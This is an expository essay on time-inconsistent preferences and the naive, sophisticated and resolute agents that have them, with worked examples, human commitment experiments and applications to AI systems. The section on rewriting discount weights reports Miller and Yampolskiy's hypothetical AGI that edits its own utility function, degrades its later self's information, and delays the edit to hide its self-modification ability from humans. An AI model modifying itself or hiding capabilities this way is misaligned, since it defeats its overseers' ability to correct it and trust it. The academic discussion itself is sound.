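Naive and sophisticated agents can differ very little in code. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) implements both as one program and uses it to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. The program values an action by adding its immediate utility to the value of what the agent expects to happen next. It multiplies utility d steps ahead by 1/(1+kd), where k controls how steeply the agent discounts.

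To work out what will happen next, the program predicts the agent's next choice by calling itself with a delay as an argument. For the naive agent this delay is d+1, so the predicted self evaluates its options from the present self's standpoint and chooses what the present self would want. For the sophisticated agent it is 0, so the predicted self treats its own moment as the present, as the agent's next self really will. Both agents use the true delay, d+1, to value the outcome of the predicted choice. They have the same preferences and differ only in how they predict their next choice.

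Evans and colleagues illustrate this with two people looking for somewhere to eat. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café. It passes a doughnut shop, and once she is close, she goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, foresees that she would do the same and takes a longer route to the café. When the researchers asked 120 people to explain the two routes, the highest-rated explanations were that Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it.

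Naive choice can also mislead an observer about what an agent wants. In another example, an agent eats doughnuts twice and goes to the café once. A model that assumes consistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model, which allows for temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that it prefers the café.

The shared program weakens the case that naive agents need no self-model. This naive agent predicts its own later choices, but wrongly, and changing one of the program's arguments would correct the predictions. A planner that searches for the best sequence of actions need not represent its later choices as choices, but a more general agent that models other decision-makers may already have most of what it needs to model itself.

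### Learning from past postponements

The main objection to the naive model is that a capable agent would eventually notice that it keeps departing from its plans. Hu and Zhou show how this could happen when an agent faces the same stopping problem repeatedly. After each round, the agent observes when it actually stopped and revises its strategy. In their example with immediate costs, it reaches the sophisticated strategy after a finite number of rounds.

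In the report-writing example, the naive person postpones in weeks 1 to 3 and writes in week 4. After observing this, they expect any delay to last until week 4, at a cost that counts as 6.5, so they plan to write in week 1 or, failing that, in week 2. But if they would write in week 2, they can postpone in week 1, because waiting until week 2 counts as 2.5 and writing immediately counts as 3. After two revisions they reach the sophisticated strategy, and further revisions change nothing.

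This kind of learning requires the agent to remember earlier rounds, recognise the problem when it returns and attribute the result to its own choices. An AI system that starts each episode without a record of the previous one may meet none of these conditions. A system with access to its own logs could compare its plans with its actions, as Lamont and colleagues did as outside observers.

O'Donoghue and Rabin doubt that people's ample experience of their own delays is enough to make them sophisticated. They observe that people can know they are generally too optimistic about finishing projects and still be too optimistic about the current one. An agent can therefore be partially naive: it knows it is present-biased but underestimates how much.

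Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, models this by giving the agent a true β and a higher β that it believes its later selves will have. The agent uses the higher β to predict what they will do, assuming they will be sophisticated, and then makes its own choice using the true β. He solves the report-writing problem for a true β of 0.5.

| Believed β | Week in which the agent writes the report |
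|---|---|
| 0.5 to just under 0.615 | 2 |
| 0.615 to just under 0.625 | 1 |
| 0.625 to 1 | 4 |

An agent that believes its β is 0.65 has recognised most of its bias, yet it behaves exactly like a fully naive agent. An agent that believes its β is 0.62 writes in week 1, as a time-consistent agent would, because it wrongly expects that if it delayed, it wouldn't write until week 3. More accurate beliefs therefore don't steadily improve behaviour, or even change it in a consistent direction.

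Sarver proves that in any given problem, a partially naive agent behaves exactly like a sophisticated one if its belief is close enough to the truth. But how close depends on the problem, and for any error, however small, there is a problem in which the agent loses a lot by postponing. In the example where costs rise by 10% each period and β is 0.9, an agent that believes its β is 0.91 still postpones every time. It expects the next self to act, because it predicts that self will weigh the cost of waiting at 0.91 × 1.1 = 1.001 times the cost of acting immediately. Each later self postpones because it makes the same prediction about the one after it.

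An AI that learns to predict itself could therefore become sophisticated in tasks it does often and remain naive in unfamiliar ones. Naivety is most dangerous in long tasks where each delay seems to do almost no harm, because the agent can repeat a small error in self-prediction many times before anything forces it to act.

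## Sophisticated choice and self-binding

An agent that correctly predicts what its later selves will do can either choose the best action given that behavior, which Strotz called consistent planning, or interfere with their choices, which he called precommitment. Both count as sophisticated, and which one an agent uses depends largely on the tools it has.

### Reasoning backwards through later selves

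In the two-self example, a sophisticated self 1 first predicts self 2's choice. Self 2 values the early reward at 9 and the late one at 6, so it will take the early one. The early reward is worth only 5 to self 1, so self 1 stops and gets 8.

Game theorists call this method backward induction. Each self is a separate player that controls a single action and values the resulting rewards by its own weights. In a longer task, one starts with the last self, because nobody acts after it, and works out what it would do in every situation it might face. Taking those choices as fixed, one then works out what the self before it would do, and so on back to the present.

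The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy under which no self can do better, judged by its own weights, by changing only its own action. This must hold in every situation, including those that never arise. If self 1 stops, self 2 never gets to choose, but self 1 stops because of what self 2 would have chosen. Lattimore and Hutter describe such a policy as one that the selves could agree to play and would then have no incentive to abandon.

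The game-theoretic treatment grew out of Strotz's work. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) traces it through Robert Pollak (1968) and Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari (1973), who treated selves as players in a game, but less formally than later authors.

An equilibrium can be worse for every self than another available outcome. Stopping is worth 8 to self 1 and 0 to self 2, while the late reward is worth 9 to self 1 and 6 to self 2, so both prefer the late reward. Self 2 would gain from a believable promise to take the late reward. But once self 1 has continued, self 2 gains even more by breaking that promise. Self 1 knows this, so it stops.

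A sophisticated agent can also behave in ways that no single set of weights explains. Lattimore and Hutter show this with a variation where the early option pays 1 at time 2 instead of 3. Self 2 now values the early reward at 3, so it takes the late one, and self 1 continues. Self 1 switches from stopping to continuing because an option it never wanted got worse. An agent that maximised one weighted sum would not switch, because if it preferred stopping to the late reward before, it still would. Someone inferring an AI's goals from both choices would therefore find no fixed weights that fit them, barring an exact tie.

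Foresight does not always change behaviour. Suppose someone divides a fixed stock of goods over three periods, with a β of 1/2 and a δ of 1, and their satisfaction in each period is the logarithm of what they consume. They consume half the stock in the first period, whether they are naive or sophisticated. The naive person expects to consume a quarter of the stock in each remaining period, but actually consumes a third and then a sixth. The sophisticated person consumes the same amounts but predicts them correctly. Self 2 consumes a fixed fraction of whatever self 1 leaves, and because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, this fraction only adds a constant to self 1's valuation. Predicting the fraction wrongly therefore doesn't change how much self 1 leaves.

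Pollak proved this equivalence for logarithmic satisfaction. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, extend it with a parameter θ, which measures how strongly a person resists uneven consumption and equals 1 for the logarithm. The sophisticated person saves a larger share than the naive one if θ is above 1 and a smaller share if it is below 1, whatever the discount weights. Groneck and colleagues point out that foresight need not make a present-biased person save more, because today's self responds to later selves that are also sophisticated. Their result no longer holds once they add risky labour income or limits on borrowing.

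### More than one equilibrium

Backward induction starts from the last self, and an endless task has none. Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 18 shows that a subgame-perfect equilibrium still exists for any discount matrix. They assume that there are finitely many possible actions and observations, that rewards are bounded, and that rewards in the distant future cease to matter to each self. The proof cuts the task off after some number of steps, solves the shortened task by backward induction, and repeats this with later and later cutoffs. Some sequence of these solutions converges to a policy for the endless task, and this policy is an equilibrium.

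However, there may be several equilibria. In the postponement environment, where stopping at step n gives a reward of n/(n+1), an agent that cares about only the current step and the next one has exactly two. In the first, it would stop at any odd step and wait at any even step, and in the second it would do the reverse. At each step, the agent prefers to wait if it expects to stop at the next step, because the reward will be slightly larger, and prefers to stop if it expects to wait at the next step, because any later reward is beyond its window. It therefore receives 1/2 at step 1 in the first equilibrium and 2/3 at step 2 in the second, while the naive agent receives zero.

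A deadline would settle the matter, but it would make the first two selves' choices depend on a date that neither of them cares about. The last self before the deadline would stop, the one before it would wait, and the choices would alternate like this back to the first self. The agent would stop at step 2 if the task ended at step 100, but at step 1 if it ended at step 101.

The number of equilibria also grows with the window. By the same reasoning, an agent with a window of H steps would stop at every Hth step, starting at any of the first H steps. With a 100-step window there are 100 equilibria, and the reward ranges from 1/2 to 100/101.

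Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self can choose between the equilibria because it moves first. It would choose to wait, expecting self 2 to stop for 2/3. But self 2 could reason the same way and prefer the other pattern, in which it waits and self 3 stops for 3/4. If every self could pick the equilibrium that suits it best, each would wait and the agent would never stop, just as if it were naive. The first self's choice determines which equilibrium the later selves follow only if they treat it as binding.

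As a result, someone who knew an AI's exact discount weights, and knew that it foresaw its own behaviour, might still be unable to predict what it would do in an open-ended task. Lattimore and Hutter call the question of how selves would select an equilibrium "surprisingly understudied" and see it as another reason to build agents with time-consistent weights. The problem is less serious in tasks with a known end. Groneck and colleagues, for example, use backward induction to find a unique equilibrium in their saving problem.

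### Computing an equilibrium policy

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms are not designed to find these equilibria. They assume that the best plan from any later point is also part of the best plan from the start, which is true for a time-consistent agent but fails when the selves disagree. Lesmana and Pun propose an algorithm called backward policy iteration for tasks with a fixed end. It works from the last step to the first, improving each self's action by that self's own standards while holding the later selves' actions fixed. Lesmana and Pun prove that it reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium. They also derive versions that learn from simulated experience and demonstrate them on an investment problem.

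*Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks that never end. If a policy must pick a definite action based only on the current state, there may be no equilibrium. This is compatible with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, which allows policies to depend on the whole history, including whether the current step is odd or even. Bayraktar and colleagues show that an equilibrium generally exists if a policy based only on the current state may randomise. To find one, they add a small bonus for unpredictability, which gives each self's best response an explicit formula, and then shrink the bonus towards zero.

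They also criticise earlier reinforcement learning research for computing the best policy under non-exponential discounting without recognising that later selves would abandon it. A system with inconsistent discount weights is sophisticated only if its designer chooses an algorithm that searches for an equilibrium or the system learns to predict its own later choices.

### What binding is worth

If self 1 in the two-self example could lock in the late reward, it would get 9 instead of 8. It would therefore give up as much as 1 unit of value, or half a unit of immediate reward, to be able to do so. Self 2's freedom would reduce the value of continuing from 9 to 5, but self 1 wouldn't give up 4 to remove that freedom, because it can already get 8 by stopping. It would give up as much as 4 only if stopping were impossible.

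Self 1 could also attach a fine to the early reward. Self 2 gives time 2 a weight of 3, so a fine of f at time 2 reduces the early reward's value to self 2 by 3f. To make self 2 choose the late reward, this reduction must exceed 3 units, so f must be more than 1. If the fine works, self 2 never pays it and self 1 gets its full 9.

Setting the fine requires an accurate prediction. Suppose self 1 believes that self 2 will weight times 2 and 3 by 2 and 1, when the true weights are 3 and 1. Self 1 then expects self 2 to value the early reward at 6 and the late one at 5, so a fine of 0.6 looks sufficient. But with the true weights, self 2 values the early reward at 7.2 even after the fine, so it takes the reward and pays the fine. Self 1 ends up with 4.4, less than the 8 it could have had by stopping and less than the 5 that a wholly naive self 1 receives.

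Binding can also prevent a useful change of plan. Lesmana and Pun argue that a plan fixed at the start may work poorly if the environment changes in ways the agent didn't anticipate, especially over a long period. They give the example of a learning agent that acts for a human and should remain able to revise its plans as its information improves.

### Rewriting the discount weights

Miller and Yampolskiy consider an AGI that can edit its own utility function. It initially gives a reward t periods away the hyperbolic weight 1/(1+t), then changes the weight to 1/(1+t+m), where m is the number of periods since the change. Suppose the agent that had to choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday makes this edit on Monday. On Tuesday m is 1, so it weights the 16 by 1/2 and the 30 by 1/3. The rewards are then worth 8 and 10, as they were on Monday, so the agent waits for the 30.

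An AI would usually resist changes to its utility function, since a changed one would serve its present goals worse. But Miller and Yampolskiy, following the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, note an exception for changes that improve how other agents behave. For example, an AI that visibly made itself dislike giving in to blackmail might receive fewer threats. An agent with time-inconsistent preferences can treat its future selves as other agents, so it may gain by changing what they want.

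Miller and Yampolskiy also argue that an agent cannot, by definition, find its later self's different choices acceptable. Its utility function already specifies how to trade off the dates involved, and if it endorsed its later self's trade-off, it would already have that preference. The argument works for the hyperbolic agent, which gives every future date some weight, but not for an agent that gives both options zero weight, because its utility function then specifies no preference between them.

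They list several reasons why even an agent with a motive might not make the edit. Its creators may have prevented it from changing its utility function, or it may dislike such changes for their own sake. It may find another way to control its later self, such as leaving that self with less intelligence or worse information so that it defers to earlier instructions. Weakening the later self in this way is risky if it will face situations that the earlier one couldn't foresee. The agent might also delay the edit because something else is more urgent or because it doesn't want humans to discover that it can modify itself.

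Their last reason is that the new formula needs a reliable measure of elapsed time, which relativity complicates for an agent that travels very fast or near a black hole. Ordinary software could have a similar problem if it pauses, restarts from a saved copy or runs as several copies. Two copies with different values of m would weight the same dates differently. A self that could reset its clock could also undo the edit.

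### What frozen weights do

The edit freezes the first self's weights, so every later self gives each calendar date the same weight as the first self did. In the discount matrix, this means d(k, t) = d(1, t), which satisfies the condition in Theorem 13 with α = 1 for any dates that the first self cares about. The agent becomes time-consistent, but how it behaves afterwards depends on the weights it froze.

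A hyperbolic discounter becomes steadily more patient. After m days, its weight relative to today is (1+m)/(2+m) for a reward tomorrow and (1+m)/(31+m) for a reward 30 days away.

| Days since freezing | Tomorrow's weight relative to today's | Relative weight 30 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3% |
| 1 | 67% | 6% |
| 30 | 97% | 51% |
| 365 | 99.7% | 92% |

Without the edit, the agent's relative weights would stay at 50% and 3% forever. With it, later selves become patient because they inherit the first self's relative weights on distant dates. The first self cares little about day 365 or day 395, but it cares about them almost equally. A present-biased agent with beta-delta weights changes faster. The factor β reduces the weight of all future dates by the same proportion, so from the next step onwards it no longer affects any comparison, and the agent discounts exponentially by δ.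 An agent that makes the edit ends up with a long horizon if its weights are hyperbolic, or if they are beta-delta with δ close to 1.

A moving-horizon agent fares very differently. The table shows the weights on six steps for an agent with a three-step window in three cases: with no binding, after self 1 permanently freezes its weights, and when self 1 binds only selves 2 and 3 and self 4 then binds selves 5 and 6.

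| Self choosing at | No binding | Permanent freeze | Repeated temporary freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| Step 2 | – 1 1 1 0 0 | – 1 1 0 0 0 | – 1 1 0 0 0 |
| Step 3 | – – 1 1 1 0 | – – 1 0 0 0 | – – 1 0 0 0 |
| Step 4 | – – – 1 1 1 | – – – 0 0 0 | – – – 1 1 1 |

Self 1 has a reason to choose either kind of freeze, because both stop self 2 from giving up a reward inside self 1's window for a larger one just beyond it. But after a permanent freeze, the agent cares only about rewards in its original window. From step 4 on it has no preferences, so it no longer counts as an agent in Lattimore and Hutter's framework, which requires every self to give some weight to at least one reward still to come.

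The temporary freeze produces the same weights as a fixed-episode agent with three-step episodes. A moving-horizon agent that kept binding its successors in this way would turn itself into a fixed-episode one. Self 1 has no preference between the two kinds of freeze, or about what else it might write into self 4, because these choices only make a difference from step 4 onwards. Its weights therefore don't determine the agent's behaviour after the first window, and that behaviour could depend on details as minor as which edit is easiest to make.

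A fixed-episode agent has no motive to bind its later selves, since its selves already agree within the episode and the present self does not care what happens afterwards. Even a tiny loss of reward would deter it from doing so.

Self-binding thus makes the agent act consistently on the preferences of whichever self first gains the power to bind later selves. It extends the agent's horizon only if that self already gave some weight to the distant future.

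### Do people pay to bind themselves?

Economists have looked for self-binding in people by offering them restrictions whose only benefit is to limit their later choices. A time-consistent person has no reason to accept such a restriction, so people who accept one seem to have a conflict between their present and future selves and to be aware of it.

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports an experiment in which a Philippine bank offered 710 clients a savings account that they could not draw on until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, and 202 clients (28.4%) opened it. After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among all those offered the account than in a control group. The clients had earlier answered hypothetical questions about receiving money sooner or later. Women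 whose answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to open the account, as sophistication would predict. The effect for men was similar but not statistically significant.

A later experiment casts doubt on what accepting a commitment reveals. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) studied 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Participants chose between $80 with no conditions and $80 payable only if they visited at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment was chosen by 64%, 49% and 32% of them, respectively. Participants could also choose $80 payable only if they visited fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27% and 34% did so. About half of the people who accepted a condition to visit more also accepted one to visit less.

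A steady wish to control a later self would not explain why someone accepts both contracts. Carrera and colleagues attribute much of the demand to errors in judging what the contracts were worth and a tendency to accept novel offers. They also told some participants about their past attendance and warned them that members tend to overestimate their future visits. This made people more aware of their present bias but reduced their demand for the contracts that required more visits. Demand plausibly fell because people who expect to fall short also expect to lose the $80.

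The participants were not completely naive. They valued getting their future selves to the gym at an average of $1.78 per extra visit, according to a separate measure that compared their forecasts with what they would pay for attendance incentives. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the average true β was 0.55, while people believed it to be 0.84. The contracts changed behaviour, since participants randomly given the 12-visit condition went 3.5 more times on average. But the researchers estimate that people who chose the contracts were worse off by about $8 to $19 each.

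People can also choose commitments that are too weak, as self 1 did with its fine of 0.6. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2020) offered low-income people in the Philippines a savings plan with regular instalments and let them choose the penalty for missing a payment. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's summary, 27% took it up. Average savings rose substantially, but 55% of those who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty. People who scored higher on measures of sophistication were less likely to sign up or to default, and chose larger penalties if they did sign up. John suggests that partly sophisticated people knew they needed a commitment but underestimated how strong it had to be.

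Other results are mixed. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2019), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, let customers of two grocery delivery programmes commit to food they had ordered in advance. About half did so, but customers with more inconsistent choices were less likely to commit. Carrera and colleagues cite a study of data-entry workers in which demand for commitment was associated with signs of inconsistency, but only after the workers had repeated experience with the contracts. Suchy and Toussaert (2024), in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, registered a trial with a target of 200 participants to test how far such demand reflects mistakes. The trial is finished, but the registry entry, last updated in August 2025, gives no results.

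Together, the experiments show that some people bind themselves and that this can change what they do. They are weaker evidence that people bind themselves because they have correctly predicted what they would later do.

### From people to self-editing software

Backward induction applies to software as it does to people, because it requires only that an agent's selves weigh outcomes differently and predict correctly. But we can learn almost nothing about AI systems from the rates at which people accept commitments, because those rates depend on human errors, on how the offer was made and on how much people valued what they were committing to.

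The gym experiment does suggest a useful check. An AI system might accept a restriction on its future actions because of a conflict with its later selves, or because it tends to agree to whatever it is offered. A researcher could offer the system restrictions in opposite directions. If it accepted both, this would be poor evidence that it wanted to control its later choices.

Self-editing would avoid some of the difficulties people face. John's savers had to estimate how strong a penalty they needed, but an agent that copies its present weights to its successors doesn't have to estimate how strong a later temptation will be. The agent also gives up less flexibility than a saver with a locked account, who can't use the money when circumstances change. Its successors keep all their options and can respond to new information by the agent's present standards.

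Editing also affects whether the binding lasts. People usually depend on someone else, such as a bank or an experimenter, to enforce a commitment. A program that restricts its successor's actions may leave that successor with the same access to the code, and so with both the motive and the means to remove the restriction. Rewriting the successor's weights instead removes the motive, because the successor then has the earlier self's preferences.

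But such an edit may be hard to make. Miller and Yampolskiy's agent has an explicit formula with a discount function that it can replace. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning may not contain such a formula, and whatever preferences it has may be spread across many parameters. To change them, it would probably have to influence its own training without being able to specify the result precisely. Like John's savers, it would then have to guess how strong a measure would be enough.

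## Resolute choice

A resolute agent carries out its earlier plan even though nothing stops its later self from replanning. It avoids the burdens of self-binding, in which an agent pays for a lock, risks a fine or rewrites its own preferences so that a later self will carry out the plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen gave the best-known defence of resolute choice. His critics doubt that the later self has any reason to follow the plan.

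### Three conditions on choice over time

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) sets out several plausible conditions on choice over time and argues that they can conflict. In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek uses three of them to distinguish naive, sophisticated and resolute choice.

Dynamic consistency requires that if a plan is acceptable at the start, the rest of it remains acceptable at each later choice the agent reaches. This requirement is plausible only if the agent has learned nothing unforeseen in the meantime.

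Game theorists say a decision problem is in normal form when the agent picks a whole plan at once, and in extensive form when it makes the choices one at a time. Normal and extensive form coincidence requires the agent to aim for the same outcome in both forms.

Separability requires a choice to depend only on what lies ahead. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, explains it by imagining that the agent faces its remaining options as a new problem with no history. The agent must make the same choice at that point in the original problem as it would in the new one.

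An agent whose preferences shift can't always meet all three. In the two-self example, self 1 can stop, or it can continue and leave self 2 to choose between an early and a late reward. If self 1 could settle everything with one choice, it would pick the late reward.

| Approach | Plan at time 1 | What happens | Value to selves 1 and 2 | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Late reward | Early reward | 5, 9 | Dynamic consistency |
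| Sophisticated | Stop | Stop | 8, 0 | Normal and extensive form coincidence |
| Resolute | Late reward | Late reward | 9, 6 | Separability |

The naive agent adopts a plan whose second half it will reject. The sophisticated agent never does that. It would pick the late reward in a single choice, but it stops when it has to choose step by step. The resolute agent gets the late reward whether it chooses once or step by step. This requires self 2 to turn down the early reward, which it would take if it faced the same two options without an earlier plan.

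According to Verbeek, an agent meets all three conditions exactly when its preferences satisfy the usual requirements of decision theory, including stability. A time-consistent agent therefore never has to choose between the three approaches.

### The pragmatic argument

Most writers reject naive choice because naive agents do badly by their own standards. McClennen makes the same objection to sophisticated choice. In the two-self example, both selves do better under resolute choice, and the only obstacle is the agent's own disposition to reconsider at every step. If doing badly by its own standards is a good reason for a naive agent to become sophisticated, it is also a good reason for a sophisticated agent to become resolute.

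Menahem Yaari, one of the economists who modelled a person's successive selves as players in a game, concluded that someone whose preferences shift must settle for second best. McClennen replies that these selves can cooperate.

Resoluteness also lets an agent avoid paying to bind itself. Take the agent that must choose on Tuesday between 16 immediately and 30 on Wednesday, and suppose that on Monday it can hire someone to make the choice for it, for a fee of 2 out of the 30. A sophisticated agent pays, because the remaining 28 is worth 9.3 to its Monday self, while the 16 it would otherwise take on Tuesday is worth only 8. The 28 is worth 14 to its Tuesday self. If the agent could wait without hiring anyone, it would receive the full 30, worth 10 to the Monday self and 15 to the Tuesday self, so both would gain. The agent would also remain free to respond to surprises.

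But without the option of hiring someone, the argument fails in this example. A sophisticated agent takes the 16 on Tuesday, because waiting is worth only 15 to the Tuesday self. A resolution to wait therefore benefits the Monday self at the Tuesday self's expense. In the version with hiring, the Tuesday self gains because the resolution avoids a fee that the Monday self would otherwise have imposed.

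McClennen accepts a limit of this kind. He says resoluteness could let an agent tyrannise its later selves, and he defends only the cooperative sort, in which the plan must leave the selves better off than they would be without coordination. His resolute agent may also drop a plan if events don't unfold as it expected. He adds that doubts about one's own capacity to choose rationally weaken the case for resoluteness.

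Verbeek describes a stricter limit, under which McClennen claims that resolute choice is superior only if the earlier and later selves agree about which outcome is best. The two-self example would not meet this condition, because self 2 likes the early reward best, even though both selves prefer the late reward to stopping.

Once self 1 has continued, stopping is no longer possible. Self 2 can take 9, or keep the plan and take 6. Self 1's expectation that self 2 would keep the plan produced the advantage of 6 over 0, and self 2 already has that advantage whichever option it takes. Anyone defending resolute choice has to explain why self 2 should now give up 3 to keep the plan.

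### Judging the procedure instead of the act

David Gauthier argues that we should judge ways of deciding, and then judge acts by whether they come from a good one. Parfit (2001) states the view this way: a disposition is rational if having it will be expectably best for us, and an act is rational if it results from such a disposition.

Gauthier worked out a rule in a 1994 paper on assurances and threats, and *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) shows how it extends to resolutions. When the time comes to act, the agent carries out its resolution unless doing so would leave it worse off than if it had never made one. With no resolution, self 1 would have stopped and self 2 would have got 0. Carrying out the resolution gives self 2 a value of 6, so self 2 takes the late reward. Under this rule, the agent does not compare the 6 with the 9.

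*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a difficult case for this rule. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You are free to change your mind after that. The contract rules out side bets, hypnosis and forgetting the relevant facts.

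Almost anyone would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon the money has either arrived or not, and drinking the toxin brings only the illness. If you know tonight that you will have no reason to drink it, it is hard to see how you can intend to. Kavka concludes that our reasons for action constrain our intentions much as evidence constrains our beliefs, so nobody can form an intention merely because having it would benefit them.

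The later self ranks the options in the same order as in the two-self example. Having the money without drinking is best, having the money and drinking is second, and having no money is worst. But the earlier selves differ. Self 1 wants self 2 to take the late reward, whereas the person at midnight, like the later self, would rather have the money and not drink. The puzzle therefore involves no shift in preferences, only the question of why anyone should carry out a plan after its benefit has arrived.

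According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier and McClennen hold that if someone did well to adopt the plan of drinking the toxin, rationality requires them to drink it. People who find this absurd treat it as a reason to reject their theories. The entry also includes Parfit's story of a man who is threatened by a robber. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that threats no longer work on him, and he begs the robber to kill his children. Taking the drug was sensible, but it doesn't seem to follow that what he says under its influence is rational. Similarly, self 1 might have an excellent reason to make the agent resolute, even if self 2 then acts irrationally by keeping the plan.

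### Whether the later self has a reason

McClennen discusses two defences of separability. The first is that an agent can act only on the preferences it has when it acts, because a past preference cannot move anyone now. He replies that an agent's past decision can be part of its present reason to do what it decided. The second, for which he cites Peter Hammond (1988), is that consistency requires separability, so a choice at some point in a longer problem should match the choice one would make if one faced the same options afresh. McClennen answers that people have argued about this for forty years and many have the opposite intuition. An appeal to results might settle the dispute, but he thinks results favour resoluteness.

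Verbeek reports David Velleman's objection to judging a procedure for choosing by its results. Velleman holds that finding the correct procedure is a theoretical question. If we selected the procedure for its success, we would already be using a procedure of rational choice, and the argument would be circular. Verbeek hesitates to endorse this objection, because the argument is circular only for someone who already thinks that accepting a procedure depends on whether it is true. But he agrees that success alone doesn't show that a procedure is rational.

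A more direct problem is that different selves evaluate the same results differently. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* illustrates this with someone who plans to watch one episode of a television series during a coffee break, but after watching it prefers to watch another. Her rankings match those of the two selves, with one episode in place of the late reward, none in place of stopping and two in place of the early reward. Gauthier's rule leads her to watch one episode, which is what she wants before the break. After that episode, she would prefer a rule that let her watch two, so Gauthier's rule is no longer best if rules are judged by her current preferences.

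In a 1997 paper, Gauthier tried a different rule for temptation. A viewer who wants a second episode today may still prefer to stop at one tomorrow, and he proposed that she act on that more distant preference. But while tempted, she would rather follow a rule of resisting on every day except today, and nothing about pursuing her own preferences forbids that exception.

The same paper argues that McClennen's appeal to cooperation also fails. If the selves are separate agents, self 2 did not exist when self 1 made the plan, so self 2 never agreed to it. Self 2 is like a farmer who returns from a break to find that a neighbour, hoping for help in return, has harvested the rest of his field unasked. The farmer may be ungrateful if he doesn't help the neighbour, but he isn't failing to pursue his own ends. If the selves are instead one agent at different times, that agent has changed its mind,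 and we don't normally think that people must serve preferences they have abandoned. The philosopher Michael Bratman has raised a related objection, that the earlier self is no longer around to cooperate with.

McClennen's argument therefore supports the claim that agents benefit from being resolute more strongly than the claim that self 2 should take the late reward. It explains why self 1 has a reason to want a resolute successor and why self 2 should be glad that self 1 expected one. But breaking the plan is also better for self 2 by the same weights that make it glad.

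Bratman defends a form of resoluteness that depends less on bargains between selves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he starts from the fact that people rely on plans to achieve anything complicated, and infers a general pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. He also asks planners to consider how they will see matters when the plan is over. A saver who spends this month's pension contribution will later regret it, so she should keep to her plan. The same applies to the viewer, who after the second episode again wishes she had watched only one. In both cases, the later self agrees with the earlier one. Bratman's condition does not clearly support drinking the toxin, since someone who has a million dollars and has not been ill has little to regret.

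Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman question whether plans are needed at all. In their example, someone takes a break from writing a memo to browse the web. No single extra second of browsing will prevent her from finishing, but enough of them will. She can stop in time without having decided in advance when to stop, as long as she sometimes passes up what would be best at that moment in order to finish the memo. This works because she wants to finish the memo throughout. Two selves that share no such goal would not have that reason to hold back.

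### Wise choice and changed preferences

In *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz (2020) proposes an intermediate policy that he calls wise choice. Like a resolute chooser, a wise chooser rejects separability, so what it is rational to do later may depend on what the agent has already done or planned. Like a sophisticated chooser, it predicts its later choices by backward induction, and it accepts that choosing step by step may lead to a different outcome from choosing all at once. It bases these predictions on its present preferences, conditional on having reached the later situation by whatever history led there.

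Rabinowicz is mainly concerned with agents whose attitudes to risk violate standard axioms, but the idea also applies to the two-self example if we ask what self 2 would prefer once the agent has adopted a plan. If the plan makes no difference to self 2's preferences, self 2 will take the early reward, so a wise self 1 stops. If having a plan reduces the value of breaking it by more than 3 units, self 2 will take the late reward, and self 1 can predict this and continue. A wise agent relies on a plan only when it has reason to expect the plan to affect its later choice.

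This makes resoluteness look like a change of preference. Self 2 behaves as if it would be fined for taking the early reward, except that the fine is internal and nobody had to set it. Rabinowicz's earlier paper *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995) describes resolute choice as adjusting one's preferences to the chosen plan. Bratman has moved toward this view, suggesting in more recent work that when rationality calls for sticking to a plan, there may be pressure to change the preferences that oppose it. Kavka mentions but sets aside people who take such pride in keeping promises to themselves that they could win the million dollars.

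According to McClennen, a resolute agent acts as if it valued following through because it understands what it gains by coordinating with its other selves. He denies that he is relying on a taste for keeping plans, and an agent that merely liked keeping plans would not need his argument.

The two explanations can lead to different behaviour. Suppose self 2 incurs a fixed penalty of 4 units of value for breaking a plan. It then takes the late reward, because the early one is worth only 5 after the penalty. But if the early option gave a reward of 4 at time 2 instead of 3, it would be worth 12, or 8 after the penalty, and self 2 would break the plan. An agent that follows McClennen's reasoning would still keep it, because the plan still gives the selves 9 and 6, while the alternative still gives them 8 and 0. The pattern reverses when a plan benefits only the earlier self, as in the Monday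 example without a fee. There, an agent with a strong enough taste for keeping plans would wait, but McClennen's argument gives it no reason to.

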